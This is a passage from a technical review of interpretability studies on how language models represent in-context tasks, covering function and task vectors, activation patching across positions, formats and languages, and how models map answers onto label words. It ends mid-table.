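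Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. The researchers found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that some heads first learn induction, a simpler mechanism, and then develop the more effective function-vector mechanism from it.

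This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that function-vector heads need an induction stage. Some of them never had a high induction score. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so components other than function-vector heads must account for the early gains. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads still develop.

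### Tasks that one vector carries badly

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example made by blending the original ones. They derive this from a simplified transformer with linear attention, in which a layer that sees the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) predicts, up to a constant, with the matrix

W = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ.

Several different examples can give W many independent directions. If the model blends the examples into one pair, x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ, the matrix becomes W = ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one, so every output is a multiple of ȳ.

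Such a matrix W can't generally exchange two items. Suppose W turns x into y and y back into x. Both are then multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. The only exchanges W can make are copying (y = x) and reversing the sign (y = −x).

To test this prediction, Dong and colleagues mixed a task with its inverse, as in "a → A, B → b". Here the model must switch each letter's case. The table gives Llama-7B's percentage accuracy with ten examples, then with a task vector taken from ten examples.

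| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |
| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |

On the mixed letter task, the vector usually led to the right letter but the wrong case. As predicted, vectors did well at copying (98%) and fairly well at antonyms (73%, versus 83% with examples). Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as a case of reversing the sign.

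The experiment is more convincing than the theory behind it. By the theory's logic, a rank-one matrix couldn't map countries to their capitals either, because the outputs for France and Japan would point along the same line. Actual models produce different capitals with the same vector because their later layers supply the facts. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a vector that triggers a case-swapping computation, but the vectors Dong and colleagues extracted didn't reliably trigger one.

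The letter task shows why a failed transplant is hard to interpret. Llama-7B answered every mixed query correctly with the examples in its prompt, so it had the information it needed. A researcher who looked only at the vector's 55% score might have concluded that the model hadn't inferred the rule.

Dong and colleagues got somewhat better results by patching a vector into every arrow of a few-shot prompt than by patching one into the final arrow alone. With four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B scored 67.2% on mixed tasks without patching, 70.4% with one vector at the final arrow, and 72.5% with vectors at all the arrows.

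Vectors can also fail on tasks that involve sentence structure. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted both kinds of vector for two tasks. The first was to find the negation word in a sentence such as "I do not call customer service often", and the second was to find the part that the negation affects, here "call customer service often". On queries that the models solved with ten examples, the vectors reached 80–90% accuracy on the first task but only 0–50% on the second. The second task often required an answer of several tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

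How well a vector carries a task depends on the model as well as the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors for capitalising words reached 100% accuracy in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model but 6% in a base Mistral model. In the same Mistral model, the vector for translating English into Spanish reached 92%.

### Replaying the examples' effect at every head

If one vector at one position loses information, a researcher can try to record the examples' effect throughout the model. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact equation for an attention head:

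u = w·u′ + b.

Here u is the head's output when the examples are present, and u′ is what its output would be with no attention on them. The number w is the share of attention that falls outside the examples, and b is what the head reads from them. If 30% of a head's attention falls on the examples, w is 0.7. The examples therefore weaken the head's ordinary output and add something new to it.

The researchers averaged w and b over 32 prompts with the same eight examples and different queries. They applied these averages at every head and layer while the model processed a new query without the examples. They call the full set of values a task operator. Its effect depends on the query, because w multiplies what each head computes from the query. The table gives percentage accuracies for Qwen3-8B.

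| Task | Query alone | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.0 | 68.8 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 |
| Reverse a sequence of letters | 0.0 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Remove repeated letters | 0.0 | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 90.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 |
| Competition maths problems (MATH500) | 19.0 | 61.2 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 |

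The operator came closest to the accuracy with real examples on all five tasks. On the reversal task with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the full operator reached 39.1% accuracy, which fell to 8.6% without the part applied to the query's letters and to 18.0% without the part applied to the generated letters. Reversing a sequence therefore depends on changes the examples make at many positions, while translating a word depends almost entirely on the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the "Output:" label.

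The maths results may partly reflect format. Xiong and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and took the final answer from the text after "The answer is", so examples could help by showing the model how to finish within the limit and use that phrase.

The evidence that an operator encodes a task comes from the accuracy after replay, not from the equation, which holds for any text that precedes a query, including random words. An operator that restores nearly all the effects of the examples will also restore any misreading of them. It therefore copies the model's behaviour more closely than a single vector does, but is less useful for finding where the model represents the task.

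Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested an option between one vector and a full operator. They patched a subspace, a chosen set of directions in the residual stream, for a family of tasks about factual relations. In Llama-3-8B, patching 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost by corrupting the prompt. Patching all the other dimensions restored none of it. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect, and swapping in the subspace values from another relation moved the answers towards that relation. So the information that distinguishes related tasks can fit in a small subspace even if no single direction holds all of it. Tang and colleagues caution that subspace patching can steer a model by a route it doesn't normally use.

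### Choosing heads without the correct answer

When a prompt is ambiguous, ranking heads by average indirect effect favors the task the researchers intended. The measure is how much a head raises the probability of the correct answer, and the researchers decide which answer is correct. A head that carries a rival task will score low or even below zero on queries where the two tasks have different answers. The resulting function vector therefore represents the intended task partly because the researchers searched for heads that support it.

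Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, select heads in a way that doesn't use the answer. They first measure how each head usually attends from one kind of token to another across a large body of text, and what it usually reads there. From these averages they predict the head's output for a given prompt. The prediction, which they call the mean field, ignores the order of the tokens. If z is the actual output and ẑ the prediction, the head's deviation is

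D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ),

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. A large deviation suggests that the head is responding to something specific to the prompt.

Average deviation across all heads in GPT-2 was 0.37 on few-shot prompts and 0.29 on ordinary text. The difference was smaller in Gemma-2-2B (0.50 against 0.47). When the researchers replaced every head's output with its predicted value, the models lost most of their ability to predict the few-shot answers. Adler and colleagues report that the differences z − ẑ work as function vectors, and that choosing heads by deviation gives accuracy comparable to choosing them by indirect effect. Choosing by deviation needs only one run of the model once the averages have been computed.

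Heads that track word positions also have high deviations, so a high deviation doesn't by itself show that a head carries a task, and the vector still has to pass a transplant test. The method has an advantage for ambiguous prompts because it can extract a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over 100 prompts, as Todd and colleagues did, could blend the sentiment task from some prompts with the punctuation task from others.

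### What a successful transplant shows

A vector that raises accuracy on capitals from near zero to 83% is sufficient to make the model produce capitals. But the model's weights already contained the facts about each country, as well as the translations and most of the grammar in the other tests. These results therefore show that examples can evoke a familiar task through a single vector. They are weaker evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar mapping from examples and store it in one vector.

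The test also doesn't show which familiar task the vector evokes, since a vector for "name the largest city" would score well on it too. The top five output words for GPT-J's capital vector were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, which all fit both tasks. Distinguishing the two would require a separate score on countries such as Australia, where the capital is not the largest city.

Even then, a vector taken from clear examples shows only which task those examples evoke. To test an ambiguous prompt, researchers need a vector from that prompt and, for each rival task, a reference vector that works in the same model. Such reference vectors may not exist for the review prompt. Todd and colleagues found that the sentiment function vector had little effect in GPT-J, although the model did the task well enough from examples to qualify for the test. If a function vector from the four ambiguous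 reviews also had no effect in GPT-J, the model could still have inferred sentiment from them.

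## Does the task signal survive a change of position, format or language?

Hendel, Todd and their colleagues extracted the task signal from the last token before the answer, and in most of their tests the recipient prompt had the same layout and language as the donor. Later researchers copied activations from other positions, turned open questions into multiple choice, and switched from English to other languages. Some vectors still worked after these changes, while others no longer conveyed the task or also transferred part of the donor's format.

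### Overwriting one position or all the examples

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one task and tried to make it do another by overwriting its activations with those from a "donor" prompt for the other task. They used eight tasks: writing a word in capitals, giving its first letter, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number, naming a word's sentiment, giving an antonym, and continuing a pattern such as "A B A B A". Prompts had the form "Input: cat Output: CAT", and the model scored 96–100% on all eight tasks from examples alone. An intervention counted as a transfer if it made the model's answer correct for the donor's task.

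From layer 4 onwards, a probe at the last token of the final example identified the task with 100% accuracy. At the first token of the query, accuracy peaked at 83%. The researchers averaged the activation at each of these positions over ten donor prompts and copied the average into the recipient, but the transfer rate was 0% at both positions in all 28 layers. Setting the last example token's activation to zero at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, so the model didn't need that activation to do the task.

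They then overwrote many positions at once. The table shows the results of putting the capitals task into prompts that demonstrate repetition, at layer 8, about 30% of the way through the network. A transfer here means the model answers "CAT" instead of "cat cat".

| Overwritten part of the recipient | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| All tokens of all examples | 96% |
| Output part of every example | 94% |
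| Input part of every example | 0% |
| Last example only | 0% |

The rate for overwriting all the examples fell to 60% at layer 10 and 30% at layer 12. In three other models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the same pair of tasks gave rates of 40%, 60% and 90%. The best layer was again about 30% of the way through the model.

This pair was among the most successful of the 56 combinations of donor and recipient task. Cheng and Zhang report an average success rate of 16.7% over all 56, although the full matrix in their appendix averages about 12%. Only seven combinations reached 50%, all among the capitals, repetition, letter-counting and doubling tasks. Putting the sentiment task into antonym prompts worked 6% of the time. So even overwriting every example usually failed to install the donor's task. One possible reason is that the researchers didn't overwrite the query's own tokens, which by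 layer 8 had already gathered information from the recipient's original examples.

### The position just before the answer

The 0% result doesn't contradict the successful transplants of single vectors, because those came from a different position. In this layout, the last token before the answer is the colon after the final "Output". Cheng and Zhang tested only two positions in every layer, the end of the last example and the start of the query word. They also report 0% at layer 14 for a "separator", which they don't define but list between the last example and the query. That order suggests a token before the query, not the final colon.

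Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared token positions in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They gave the models examples of 14 simple tasks, written as questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:", and copied the activation at each of these layout tokens to the same token in a prompt without examples. Copying the activation at the colon after the final "A" worked well in 12 of the 14 tasks. Copying it at the "Q", the colon after it, the line break or even the "A" restored almost nothing in most tasks, although a probe could identify the task almost perfectly at all of these tokens. Probe accuracy also stayed high on nine list tasks that shared a vocabulary, so the probes weren't just recognising the words in the prompt.

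Li and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to the task throughout the prompt but forms a transferable representation only just before it needs one. In some prompts, each answer had two parts, such as the antonym of one word and then the maker of a product. A vector from the final colon usually restored only the first part. Restoring the second required copying the activation at the comma between the parts, which worked 20–46% of the time, depending on the model.

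The effect also depends on where the activation is inserted. Copying the activation of the colon after "Q" to the same position had almost no effect, but copying it to the final colon partly restored some tasks. A transfer rate of 0% may therefore mean only that the later layers don't use the information from that position.

Cheng and Zhang also set a harder test by leaving five examples of another task in the recipient. Suppose each example's activations fully specify its task and the model weighs the examples like the Bayesian reader described earlier, with a 5% chance of a wrong label. Overwriting one example leaves one example for the donor's task and four against it. The odds against it are then 19³ to 1, or about 6,900 to 1, so the answer shouldn't change.

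The same reasoning offers another explanation for one of their main results. When they overwrote 10 of the roughly 19 output positions at random, the transfer rate was 10%, compared with 90% when they overwrote all of them. They interpret this jump as evidence that every position holds information needed for the task. But a model that followed the majority of its examples would also switch abruptly once enough examples had changed.

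Their explanation of why function vectors succeed is less convincing. They suggest that averaging over many prompts captures information spread over many positions, but their single-position vectors were also averaged, over ten prompts, and failed. Vectors from a single prompt can also work. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a vector taken from the final position of one prompt gave LLaMA-7B 83% accuracy on capitals, compared with 86% when the prompt included examples.

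Cheng and Zhang also call the query position "necessary", because adding strong noise to the query's first token in layers 0 to 14 lowered accuracy by 53–100%. But this token is part of the word that the model must capitalise or repeat, so the noise could destroy the input without affecting the task signal.

### Does the model store an output template?

Cheng and Zhang propose that the model stores a task as an output template, such as "one word" or "word, separator, word", and that this template is spread over the examples. This would explain why overwriting the outputs worked and overwriting the inputs did not. To test this, they paired tasks that perform the same operation but write the answer differently.

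| Donor's answer | Recipient's answer | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | CAT. | 0% |
| 5 | five | 0% |
| olleh | o l l e h | 5% |
| cat cat | cat, cat | 90% |

The researchers conclude from the first row that a single full stop changes the template and blocks the transfer. However, both tasks in that row write the word in capitals. If the patch carried "write in capitals" perfectly and nothing else, the model would still answer "CAT.", which the researchers would count as no transfer. The 0% shows only that the patch didn't remove the full stop, not that the operation failed to transfer. Testing the operation would require the recipient to demonstrate a different one, such as repetition, while the donor writes capitals with a full stop.

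The full stop adds a token to every example, which may also have disrupted the patch. The researchers copied activations position by position, so some may have been copied to the wrong tokens. Shuffling the positions in the successful capitals-to-repetition test cut the transfer rate from 95% to 55%. Misalignment can't be the whole explanation, though, because the comma in the last row probably adds a token too.

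Another test has the opposite flaw. The recipient's task was to repeat a word a given number of times, and the donor's was to repeat it twice. The transfer rate was 100% when the recipient's number was two and 0% when it was three or four. Cheng and Zhang see this as strong evidence that the two tasks must have the same number of output tokens. But when the recipient's number is two, both tasks have the same answer, so the model would score 100% even if the patch did nothing.

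The template idea also leaves much of the main experiment unexplained. Capitals and antonyms both produce a single word, but neither task transferred to the other. Capitals and letter counting produce very different outputs, yet they transferred 80% of the time in one direction and 100% in the other. Cheng and Zhang also report that tasks with matching token counts transferred 0–10% of the time, while a mismatched pair transferred 90% of the time. They concede that the model may infer an abstract rule and use the template only to express the answer.

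### One task vector or one for each example

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* examines whether the model represents the task in one place or across the examples. It compares a "global" task vector, taken from the last token before the answer, with "local" task vectors, taken from the answer token of each example. The researchers copied the global vector into a prompt without examples, and the local vectors into a prompt with the same number of examples but different inputs and random answers.

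The experiments used two kinds of task. Knowledge tasks, such as naming capitals, rely on facts the model has already learned. In categorisation tasks, the examples define a boundary, for instance by labelling strings of up to five characters 0 and longer ones 1. The table gives LLaMA-7B's percentage accuracy at the best layer, with vectors from a single prompt.

| Task | With examples | Global vector | Local vectors |
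|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 86 | 83 | 80 |
| Word to antonym | 86 | 75 | 81 |
| Person to religion | 87 | 49 | 80 |
| Is the string longer than five characters? | 79 | 49 | 66 |
| Is the digit at least 5? | 69 | 63 | 65 |
| In the pair (x, y), is y at least x? | 59 | 53 | 59 |

Averaging the global vector over many prompts raised its score to 92% on capitals and 71% on religions, but only to 63% on strings. Guessing between two labels would give 50%. Relative to that baseline, the local vectors recovered about 55% of the benefit of the string examples, and the averaged global vector recovered about 45%.

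This comparison favours the local vectors, because their recipient still contained examples with the right layout and the labels 0 and 1. The global vector had to supply the layout and labels as well as the boundary. When it failed, the model often produced something other than 0 or 1, which counted as wrong. Some of the gap could therefore come from missing information about the format rather than the boundary. A fairer test would put both kinds of vector into the same recipient.

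Erasing the activations of the answer tokens gives more direct evidence that the two kinds of task differ. On the capitals task, accuracy held up until the researchers had erased all of these tokens' activations. On the string task, accuracy fell gradually with each one they erased. This makes sense, because one country and its capital may be enough to suggest the task, while one labelled string doesn't settle where the boundary lies. For example, "abc → 0" fits any boundary above three characters, so the model has to combine it with examples just above and below the real boundary.

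Layer depth also helps to reconcile the findings. On the capitals task, local vectors worked best in layers 6 to 10 and the global vector in layers 12 to 15. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so the best layers for the local vectors are close to the 30% depth at which Cheng and Zhang succeeded by overwriting all the examples. For a familiar task, the model may first hold the task information at the examples' answers and gather it at the final position in later layers. If so, researchers could find the information at many positions or at one, depending on the layer they test.

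*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* suggests that the gathering works for knowledge tasks because their local vectors become similar in later layers, while those of categorisation tasks stay different. If so, averaging a prompt's local vectors should do little harm on knowledge tasks, but it lowered accuracy on capitals from 80% to 0%. Accuracy on the simplest string task stayed at 66%. The activation at "Paris" may contain too much about Paris itself for an average over several capitals to be useful.

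The results also vary between models. Vicuna-7B scored 80% on the task of comparing x and y with the averaged global vector, but only 57% with eight real examples. According to the paper, neither kind of vector works consistently across all tasks and models, and the cause is unknown.

### The same concept in different formats

Opiełka and colleagues kept the same relation between input and output but changed how the prompt presented it. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared as open questions in English and in French, and as multiple-choice questions in English, where the answer was a letter. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

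The researchers computed a function vector for each prompt from the attention heads with the highest average indirect effect across all three formats. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the same concept, vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly at right angles. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, vectors for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. These vectors therefore differed much more by format than by concept.

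Near-right angles don't mean that the vectors have nothing in common. Suppose, for illustration, that a vector has four numbers, which stand for antonyms, translation, open questions and multiple choice:

antonyms, open question: (1, 0, 3, 0)

antonyms, multiple choice: (1, 0, 0, 3)

translation, open question: (0, 1, 3, 0)

Each vector has length √10. The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/10 = 0.1, and the two open-question vectors have one of 9/10 = 0.9. Opiełka and colleagues found roughly this pattern. It arises here even though both antonym vectors contain exactly the same antonym component, because the format component is three times as large. The researchers argue that a shared concept should show up in the cosine similarity, but a small shared component could go unnoticed. Subtracting each format's average vector before the comparison would make it easier to see.

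Patching between formats shows that the vectors do have something in common. The researchers copied each head's average output from clean prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. The table shows how much patching the most effective head in the larger Llama model raised the probability of the correct answer.

| Donor format | Recipient format | Largest effect of one head |
|---|---|---|
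| French, open question | English, open question | 0.41 |
| English, open question | French, open question | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | English, open question | 0.23 |
| Multiple choice | French, open question | 0.12 |
| English, open question | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French, open question | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Activations from multiple-choice questions helped the model answer open questions, even though the vectors for the two formats were nearly orthogonal. Activations from open questions had almost no effect on multiple-choice answers, possibly because they don't help with the extra steps of comparing the options and finding the right letter.

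### Heads that encode the concept more consistently

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. For each head, they measured the similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether it was higher when the two prompts shared a concept. They summed the outputs of the best-scoring heads into what they call a concept vector.

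These were mostly different heads from those behind the function vectors. The top five heads of each kind didn't overlap in any of the four models, and the top 20 shared at most four. The overlap grew in longer lists, to 39 of the top 100 in the smaller Qwen model, so the two groups aren't completely separate. Both groups lie in similar layers.

The heads that represent the concept most consistently had little effect of their own on ordinary prompts. Patching didn't identify them as important, even between formats. Their vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples, though they could strengthen a concept that the prompt already contained. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the task and pass it on to the function-vector heads, or that they may be a separate backup that the model doesn't normally rely on.

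### What is the opposite of "salty" in a prompt that also translates?

To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Three examples demonstrate one concept, two translate English into French, and the query could belong to either task. This one follows their design:

```
big → small
early → late
open → closed
house → maison
dog → chien
salty →
```

Three of the five examples are antonyms, but the models tended to continue the translation task, which came last. For "salty", the larger Llama model gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the first part of the French word for salty, and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector taken from separate prompts containing only antonyms. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

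| Format of the antonym prompts | Added function vector | Added concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open question | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French, open question | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English, multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" from 2% to 58%. The vector from French prompts also led the model toward an opposite, but in French, with the output tokens "Su" and "dou", which begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet. The multiple-choice vector mainly made the model open a bracket, as if it were about to name an option. This vector may have contained the antonym task too, but a single output token isn't enough to tell.

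The concept vectors favoured "sweet" whatever format they came from. Another experiment used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors taken from English antonym prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, so they seem to strengthen the relation "opposite" while the prompt determines the language. In the English–French prompts, the concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats than function vectors did, but their effects were generally smaller than those of a function vector from the matching format.

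In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the output towards French translations almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, so the language signal is not specific to French. The vectors may carry something like "answer in the foreign language", which would produce French because the mixed prompt offers no other foreign language. The effect was negligible in the smaller models.

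The size of these effects depends on how much the researchers scaled the vectors. In the larger Llama model, they multiplied each vector by ten before adding it, which could move the activations outside their normal range. They chose this multiplier and the number of heads using antonym prompts, so the "salty" example comes from the same task they used to tune the method.

### Why some vectors survive rewording

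Changing only the wording seems to do less damage. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports tests of 12 tasks, each in eight wordings, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". The tests added vectors taken from one wording to prompts in another. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on antonyms was 74% whether or not the wording changed. When it did change, accuracy on capitals fell from 67% to 63%, and English-to-Spanish translation had the largest drop, from 83% to 66%. Moving between styles, such as from a natural sentence to a formula, did no more harm than moving between two wordings in the same style.

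Two features of the design may explain why these vectors were less tied to their format than those of Opiełka and colleagues. Each vector was the average activation with examples minus the average without them, so much of the wording's contribution to both should cancel out. The wordings also contained a keyword for the task, such as "opposite" or "capital", so the prompt receiving the vector already indicated the task and the vector only had to strengthen that signal. None of the wordings used multiple choice.

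The study also found that cosine similarity poorly predicts whether a vector will transfer. The task a vector came from explained 40–58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding the similarity between the two wordings' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Near-right angles between vectors from different formats are therefore a reason to test transfer, but they don't predict that it will fail.

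### When the language is part of the task

Function vectors can also transfer well between languages. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from example sentences labelled with emotions, in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They added each vector to prompts in all five languages that contained instructions but no examples. They scored the results out of 100, averaging over the emotions and penalising both missed and wrong labels.

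In Qwen3-8B, the German vector raised the score on German sentences from 16.9 to 41.9, and the English vector raised it to 44.1. In every language, vectors from the other four languages came within four points of the language's own vector or beat it. The vectors still helped when Xue and colleagues added misleading labels, such as colours and nations, to the list of possible answers. The English vector raised the score on English sentences from 0.6 to 48.6. Part of this gain could come from the model simply favouring words for emotions over those for colours and nations.

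These results are compatible with the French antonyms in the "salty" experiment. Xue and colleagues listed the possible labels in every prompt, so the vector didn't have to determine the form of the answer. An open antonym question has no such list, so a vector that carries a preference for French can change the answer.

In translation, the output language is part of the task. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) patched the outputs of function-vector heads from French-to-English prompts into a German-to-Russian prompt. The model then answered in English but kept the meaning of the German word. Patching a different group of heads changed the meaning but kept the language.

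Tang and colleagues found that the choice of output language can be encoded in a small subspace of the residual stream. Their prompts contained pairs such as "water → eau" and never named the target language. Swapping the activations in that subspace between French and Spanish prompts changed the output from French to Spanish in 66.7% of cases and from Spanish to French in 65.3%. Swapping everything outside the subspace never changed the output language.

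The same information can be part of the task or part of its presentation, depending on what the designer intended. French is part of the task when the model must translate "salty" into French, but only part of the presentation when the model must give the word's opposite and the examples happen to be in French. An activation that makes the model answer correctly may contain both, and successfully transplanting it between prompts of the same format can't separate them.

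A sentiment vector taken from multiple-choice questions might fail in the ambiguous review prompt, which expects 0 or 1, even if the model inferred sentiment in both formats. This is another reason to take the reference vectors from the matched prompts described earlier, which use the same reviews and labels but pair them differently. Subtracting one vector from the other removes most of the effect of the shared format and leaves mainly the difference between the tasks.

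## Does the model work out the answer separately from the label words?

Prompts for the same task can use different labels. One might label film reviews "positive" and "negative", another 1 and 0, and a third "foo" and "bar". Tao and colleagues propose that a model handles such prompts in two steps. An "inference function" works out the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, and a "verbalization function" then turns it into one of the labels used in the examples. They also propose that the two steps happen in different layers, and that these layers are roughly the same whatever the labels are. If so, a researcher should be able to take the answer from one prompt and have the model express it in another prompt's labels.

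### From "true" to "cat"

The main experiment is the transplant described earlier, from a prompt that uses the labels "true" and "false" into one that uses "cat" and "dog". The task is natural language inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and "true" and "cat" are the labels for pairs where it does. Tao and colleagues copied the last token's state from a prompt that the model answered with "true" into one that it answered with "dog", testing one layer at a time. Each possible output has a different interpretation.

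| Output | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "dog" | The recipient's own answer survives, so the copied state doesn't yet hold an answer that the later layers can use |
| "true" | The copied state already holds the donor's label word |
| "cat" | The answer came from the donor and the word from the recipient |
| Another word | The copied state carries something else, or the patch disrupted the model |

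Only "cat" combines the donor's answer with the recipient's vocabulary, and neither prompt produces it alone. But a disrupted model that guessed between the two labels, "cat" and "dog", would also flip to "cat" half the time. Tao and colleagues therefore treat a flip rate of 70% as adequate support and 90% as very strong.

In Gemma-7B, patches in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the output at "dog". In layers 18 to 20, the flip rate reached at least 70% for nearly all the sets of label words, which also included "yes"/"no", "foo"/"bar" and "black"/"white". Across layers 21 to 27, "true" gradually replaced "cat", as one would expect if the donor run had begun to convert its answer into its own label words.

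Tao and colleagues found the same boundary in a separate probing experiment on Gemma-7B. They trained probes to read the answer from prompts labelled "true" and "false", then applied them to prompts with other labels. The probes worked well in layers 15 to 20 but fell to chance in the last eight layers.

The transplant also worked in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. Within each model, flip rates rose sharply at the same or nearby layers on three inference datasets, a set of film reviews and a set of news articles. The news articles had four topics, so a guess was less likely to be right. On these articles, the patched model sometimes gave an answer that was not a label in either prompt, such as "science" or "technology" where the donor's label was "sci/tech", and "politics" where it was "world". These near-synonyms suggest that the copied state held the meaning of the topic rather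 than a particular word.

Tao and colleagues focused on cases where the model's accuracy was above 70%, and the pattern was weaker where accuracy was low. The results therefore describe how models use unfamiliar labels when they do the task well.

This experiment also matters for the tests of task transfer described earlier. It shows that giving the donor and recipient different label words isn't enough to prevent the patch from copying an answer, because the recipient can translate the copied answer into its own labels.

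### Could the recipient solve the task again?

The recipient could answer "cat" even if the donor hadn't worked out the answer before its state was copied. The copied state might contain a full representation of the donor's two sentences, which the recipient's later layers could then judge afresh, since the recipient's examples demonstrate the same task. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude from the first experiment only that the later layers at least put the answer into words.

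Their second experiment keeps the sentences and the labels "true" and "false" but changes the task. The recipient always does natural language inference. The donor does one of four other tasks, two about the kind of text the sentences come from and two about simple features of their wording. Suppose the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but the text belongs to the genre the donor has to recognise. The recipient should answer "false" if it judges the sentences again, and "true" if the copied state already holds the donor's answer.

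Flip rates rose sharply at the same layer as in the first experiment. In every setting but one, for Mistral-7B, they rose clearly above 50% before the layers where flips to the recipient's label words had disappeared. But the height of the peak and its layer varied between tasks. Tao and colleagues regard this evidence as weaker because changing the task may also change much else in the early layers.

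The 50% baseline may also be too low for the two wording tasks. The researchers chose these because models can use such features as shortcuts for natural language inference, so the two tasks will often have the same answer. A recipient that ignored the donor's answer and solved its own task could therefore match the donor more than half the time. This is less of a problem for the tasks about the kind of text.

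The second experiment also needed instructions, because just labelling the examples by the alternative rule didn't give adequate accuracy in any of the prompt layouts. The researchers therefore put an instruction before each example. The results support the claim that the donor works out its answer in the early and middle layers, but they don't show that examples alone can get the model to do the alternative task.

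Tao and colleagues use "inference function" for whatever process produces the answer, so the term doesn't imply that the model infers the intended task. They say they can't tell whether the model really judges if one sentence follows from the other. An answer based on words the two sentences share would transfer to the label "cat" just as well.

### Sentiment words behind arbitrary labels

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, looked for the model's answer before the model turns it into a label. They gave Mistral-7B 16 film reviews labelled with arbitrary digits, then collected its internal states at the position of the next label. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these states varied most, and mapped each direction to the output words it favoured.

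In layers 14 to 21, the main directions favoured words such as "negative", "unhappy" and "harsh", or "positive", "praise" and "happily". None of these words was a label in the prompt. From layer 22 onwards, the main directions favoured number words such as "zero" and "three" instead. This matches the order Tao and colleagues propose, in which the meaning of the answer comes before its label.

The sentiment words alone are weak evidence, because the reviews differ in sentiment whatever task the model is doing. Sun and colleagues added different amounts of the "negative" direction to the model's state at layer 15. Over the range they tested, the logit of the arbitrary label for bad reviews rose by about 2, and the logit of the label for good reviews fell by about 2. The later layers thus converted a change in sentiment into a change in the logits of the arbitrary labels.

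The same test could help show whether the model labels reviews in the ambiguous prompt by sentiment or by punctuation. Adding the "negative" direction should move its answer towards 0 if it uses sentiment, but should have little effect if it uses punctuation, even if sentiment words still appear among the main directions.

Sun and colleagues then used the sentiment direction to find the attention heads involved. They shifted one head's activation at a time along this direction, rather than replacing it with an activation from a second prompt, and measured the change in the correct label's logit. The most important heads were mainly in layers 18 and 19. These heads attended to the examples' labels, especially the labels of examples in the same class as the query.

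To test whether this attention determines the answer, the researchers swapped the heads' attention between the two classes. With 20 heads swapped, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 11.33%, while random swaps had no significant effect. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model was mostly giving the opposite label. This suggests that the recipient in Tao and colleagues' experiment could arrive at "cat" by attending, in its later layers, to examples with the same answer as the copied state and then copying their label.

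The reversal was less clear in the other models, as the percentage accuracies below show.

| Model | Heads swapped | Random swaps | Attention swapped between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
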